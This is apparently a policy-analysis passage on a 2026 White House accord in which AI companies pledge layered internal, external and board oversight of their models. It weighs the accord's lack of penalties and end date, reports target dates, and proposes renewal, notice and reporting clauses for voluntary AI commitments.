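On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it independently, and a committee of the board receives the reports. The companies also promise to meet regularly to agree on standards.

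The accord carries no penalties, and no federal agency supervises it. It doesn't name auditors or require a common testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, and companies don't have to publish the results. It also seems to have no fixed term. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) prints much of the text, and those passages contain no end date, notice period or renewal procedure. They say it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but unlike the 2023 commitments, they don't provide for the accord to end once such a law is in place. The companies promised to carry out the controls "regardless of whether this is required".

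Supporters can argue that a short voluntary document was achievable, while a law was not. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that an earlier congressional report on AI had become obsolete and that consensus was elusive. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) considers the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but one that leaves questions open. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord a start. Supporters can also cite the 33/50 programme, which also had no penalties but seems to have reduced pollution even after it closed.

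Critics doubt that the accord commits the companies to much. The former CFIUS negotiator objects to the phrase "we believe each company should implement", because nobody can test a belief, and notes that the word "will" appears only in the promise to hold meetings. That is slightly unfair, since the companies also wrote that they "are committed to doing this". But Wheeler (2026) complains in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the companies remain free to define their own oversight, and Luiza Jarovsky, an AI governance expert quoted in Nautilus, says the accord leaves terms such as "alignment" undefined. The internal team may also have little power. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face attack.

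The limit may also require little change in what companies do. They were already taking some of these steps or had promised to, according to WBOI's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord leaves out the demand that would have burdened them most, which was to slow the development of new models.

Some of the vagueness may now be receding. On 3 December administration officials met the six companies and set dates for several steps, according to a White House statement that CNA (2026) reported:

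- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety.
- By the same day, the companies are to announce a process for putting internal controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for those controls.
- Also by 31 January, each "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

These are target dates, so they share the weakness of the corporate climate targets. A company that hires an auditor on 30 December and lets the contract run out in June will have met the target. The dates still improve on the accord, because outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor, even if they can't tell how good the audit is.

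### What to record before the accord ends

The elections accord was hard to judge because the Brennan Center had no test results from 2024. Researchers can avoid that problem with the White House accord by collecting evidence while it is new.

| What to record now | What it could show later |
|---|---|
| The controls each signatory had before 29 September 2026 | Whether the accord changed anything |
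| The auditor's name, and the scope and length of the contract | Whether the company renewed it when it was free not to |
| The internal team's size, and whether it can stop a training run | How much effort it would take to drop the practice |
| The first version of the minimum standards | Whether the company later loosened them |
| Training runs or releases that an audit finding delayed | Whether the controls ever cost the company anything |
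| The same facts for Microsoft, Amazon and other non-signatories | What companies did without signing |
| The dates of new laws, lawsuits and security incidents | Other reasons for keeping the controls |

The first row is the most urgent because companies are already changing their controls and may soon find it hard to reconstruct what they did before. The comparison with non-signatories will be imperfect. Microsoft, for example, already shares early models with the Commerce Department, so it is also under some outside scrutiny.

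An observer must also decide what would count as the end of the accord. It has no end date, so it can't strictly lapse, but companies might stop attending the meetings. Joint reporting under the elections accord ended before that accord did, so the first missed meeting or report would be worth noting. A formal statement from the White House would be a clearer sign, but there may never be one.

The change of president when Trump's term ends in January 2029 offers the best test. Before the last change of government, Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that companies would face less federal pressure and that safety would lose priority. The same could happen to an accord so closely associated with Trump, whichever party wins.

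Suppose the next president disowns the accord, and a signatory's contract with its auditor runs out that June. The accord probably still influences the company if it renews the contract with the same scope when no law requires an audit and similar companies that did not sign have none. If the company renews because a court settlement requires it, the renewal is not evidence of the accord's influence. If it keeps the auditor but removes dangerous capabilities from the audit's scope, the restraint has survived only in part, much as Amazon's pause on police facial recognition did.

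### Clauses for the period after expiry

Negotiators can write automatic renewal into a voluntary commitment, so that it continues unless a party objects. This might have kept the WTO's moratorium on digital duties in force. For AI pledges, each company should probably be able to leave without ending the commitment for the others. If one signatory's objection ended the whole commitment, the company with the weakest safety record would decide for everyone whether it continued.

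A notice clause would give the other companies time to respond before one leaves. The Interim Agreement required six months' notice, which suited missiles that took years to build, but an AI developer could train and release a new model in that time. It might be better to tie the notice to an event, requiring a company to announce its departure before it begins its next large training run. The clause would have no legal force in a voluntary pledge, but it would be easy to check whether a company had given notice in time.

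Continued reporting may be the most useful clause for the effort it requires. A company could promise to publish a summary of its controls for two years after leaving, even if it dropped all of them. Some investment treaties likewise contain obligations that continue after the treaty ends. Reporting would slow the loss of trust that FAS expects without inspections, and it would give researchers the kind of data they lacked for many companies in the climate study. But a company embarrassed by its record would have the most reason to break this promise too.

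The 2023 commitments were vague about what would replace them. A better clause would identify a particular law or standard, specify which promises it replaces, and set a date for a public decision if the law never passes. Canada's code shows why such a date matters, since the bill that was meant to replace it died in Parliament.

There is a good case for letting some terms lapse. Technical requirements age quickly, and a company that spends its safety budget testing for last year's dangers has less to spend on new ones. Automatic renewal can also keep a limit in place after it has stopped having any effect, as happened for years with Japan's ceiling on car exports. And companies may refuse to sign strong terms without a way out, which is why the coffee exporters accepted quotas only for a limited time.

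The two approaches suit different parts of a pledge. Procedures such as outside audits, incident reports and board review don't depend much on how capable the models are, so they could renew automatically. Thresholds and lists of dangerous abilities could expire every year or so unless the signatories updated them. If the signatories couldn't agree on new thresholds, the auditors could still report what each company was using instead.
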